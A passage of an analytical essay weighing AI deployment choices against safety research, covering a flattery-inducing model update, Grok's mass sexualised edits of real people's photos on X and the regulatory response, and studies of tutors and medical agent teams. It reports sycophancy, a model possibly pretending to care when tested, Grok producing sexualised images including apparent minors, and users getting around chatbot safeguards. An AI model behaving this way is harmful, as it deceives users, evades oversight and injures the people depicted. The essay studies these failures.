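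This case shows only that a choice decided whether a faulty model reached hundreds of millions of people. It doesn't show the same model doing good in one place and harm in another, because the update changed the model. Safety research could have helped, and to some extent it already had. Anthropic researchers had shown in 2023 that people sometimes prefer flattering answers to correct ones, so training on people's preferences can produce flattery. OpenAI lacked a test based on that knowledge and a rule that a failed test would stop the release. It promised both afterwards.

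### Sexualised images on X

In late December 2025, the social network X began letting its users edit any picture on the site with Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, Elon Musk's company xAI. People could also reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the result appeared publicly under the original post. Thousands of users asked it to show women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or transparent clothes.

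The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted over nine days around New Year, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised pictures of women. Grok had posted about 300,000 images in total in the previous nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The two estimates use different definitions and methods.

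Some of this was a technical failure. xAI's rules banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children, and Grok's output broke them. But the company had made failure likely. It had sold a "spicy" mode for sexual images since the previous summer. Ars Technica reported that xAI had told Grok, in published instructions, to assume that users had good intentions and that the words "teenage" or "girl" didn't necessarily mean someone was under age.

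Other companies' models could do some of the same things. Wired had reported in December that people were swapping tips for getting Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to put women in bikinis. Those users had to get around the safeguards and then find somewhere to post the result. X put its tool beneath every photograph, where the victim's followers could see the result. X could also check whether the person asking for an edit had posted the photograph, which an image model alone can't do.

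The incentive was again to hold users' attention. The Washington Post reported in February that xAI had loosened its limits on sexual material to keep people using Grok for longer, and that its safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Musk had promoted the feature by sharing a picture of himself in a bikini.

X changed its policy in steps over several days as pressure grew, without waiting for a scientific advance. On 9 January it let only paying subscribers make image requests to Grok on the site, and Britain's government complained that this merely made unlawful images a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on the 12th, and California's attorney general opened another on the 14th. Later that day X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing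 clothes, for all users including paying subscribers.

The change was incomplete. In early February, Reuters journalists reported that Grok's chatbot still made sexualised versions of their photographs in most of their tests, even when they told it that the person pictured hadn't agreed. Either the safeguards were technically weak or xAI had chosen not to apply them everywhere. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and a company under investigation would probably prefer the first explanation because it suggests incompetence rather than indifference.

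### Where choices run out

Good arrangements for using AI often depend on earlier safety research. The better Turkish tutor worked because developers had trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, and it usually followed the one to withhold answers. In the trial by Li and colleagues, one instructor rightly tried to stop a chatbot from answering questions that students were supposed to discuss, but it kept answering them even after several rewrites of its instructions.

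The same is true of the agent teams. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped because a Claude agent with that responsibility usually tries to protect patients. If the model didn't care about patients, or pretended to care when it noticed a test, a safety lead running on the same model wouldn't protect them. Srinivasan and colleagues were restoring good behaviour that training had already produced. Their study is also safety research, although they found a better way to deploy a model.

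X could change what Grok did for everyone in an afternoon, but nobody can also change every downloaded copy of an open-weight image model. Websites that undress people in photographs existed before Grok's editing feature, and X's new rules don't affect them. A deployer's choice can still matter a great deal, because far fewer people will look for such a website than will press a button on a social network they already use. The choice matters much less for harms that need only one determined user.

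All these cases also involve products that people could observe and withdraw. Users noticed the flattery within days, and the victims on X could see what Grok had done to them. These cases are a poor guide to harm that a model does before its release, as happened at Hugging Face.

### Comparing the two levers

None of this evidence ranks deployment against safety research, because the studies usually change one and leave the other alone. A fair comparison would change both. Paliskara and colleagues did something similar when their agents shared a computing budget, since they tested two Claude models in each arrangement. The figures show how much valuable work got done, as a share of the most that was possible:

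| Model | Separate agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |

With separate agents, switching to the better model adds 18 percentage points. Keeping Sonnet 5 and switching to a shared agent adds 20. The two changes are worth about the same, and making both adds 52 points, more than the 38 that they would add if each simply contributed its own share. Asking which change was responsible for the 52 points makes little sense, because each made the other more valuable. (The figures for Opus 5 leave out three of the 25 scenarios because of technical errors, so the comparison is slightly uneven.)

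Opus 5 is more capable, though, and not necessarily safer. To compare the effects of deployment and safety research, researchers would need two versions of the same model, one with a particular kind of safety training and one without. They might give each version to randomly chosen hospitals, some whose nurses check its answers and some whose nurses don't. They could then count the patients harmed, the patients helped and the cost in each of the four groups.

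The two measures could also overlap instead of helping each other. Suppose the original model harms 100 patients, safer training prevents 60% of the harm, and checking prevents half of any harm it is applied to. Together they leave 20 patients harmed. If the hospital starts with training, training prevents 60 cases and checking prevents 20. If it starts with checking, checking prevents 50 and training prevents 30. Someone could therefore make either measure look more important by choosing the order.

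The result would also depend on which options the researchers compared. If they compared a careless hospital with an excellent one, but only two similar models, how the technology is used would seem to matter more. Comparing a 2022 model with a 2026 one in two good hospitals would have the opposite effect. It would be fairer to compare what the same money or political effort could achieve by changing the model and by changing how hospitals use it.

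A trial should also measure how widely the improvement is adopted. Suppose a new training method halves a harm but only a fifth of developers use it, while a legal rule reduces the same harm by 30% and covers nine-tenths of the market. If every developer causes the same amount of harm, the method prevents 10% of it and the rule prevents 27%. The method would prevent more if every developer used it and the rule applied in only one country.

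Researchers could run such trials for bad tutoring, wrong medical advice and perhaps fraud, where harm is common enough to count. They can't run randomised trials of catastrophes, so they would have to rely on simulations, near misses and judgements about how well behaviour in a test predicts behaviour when the consequences are real. Those are problems for safety research, whichever approach turns out to prevent more of the ordinary harm.
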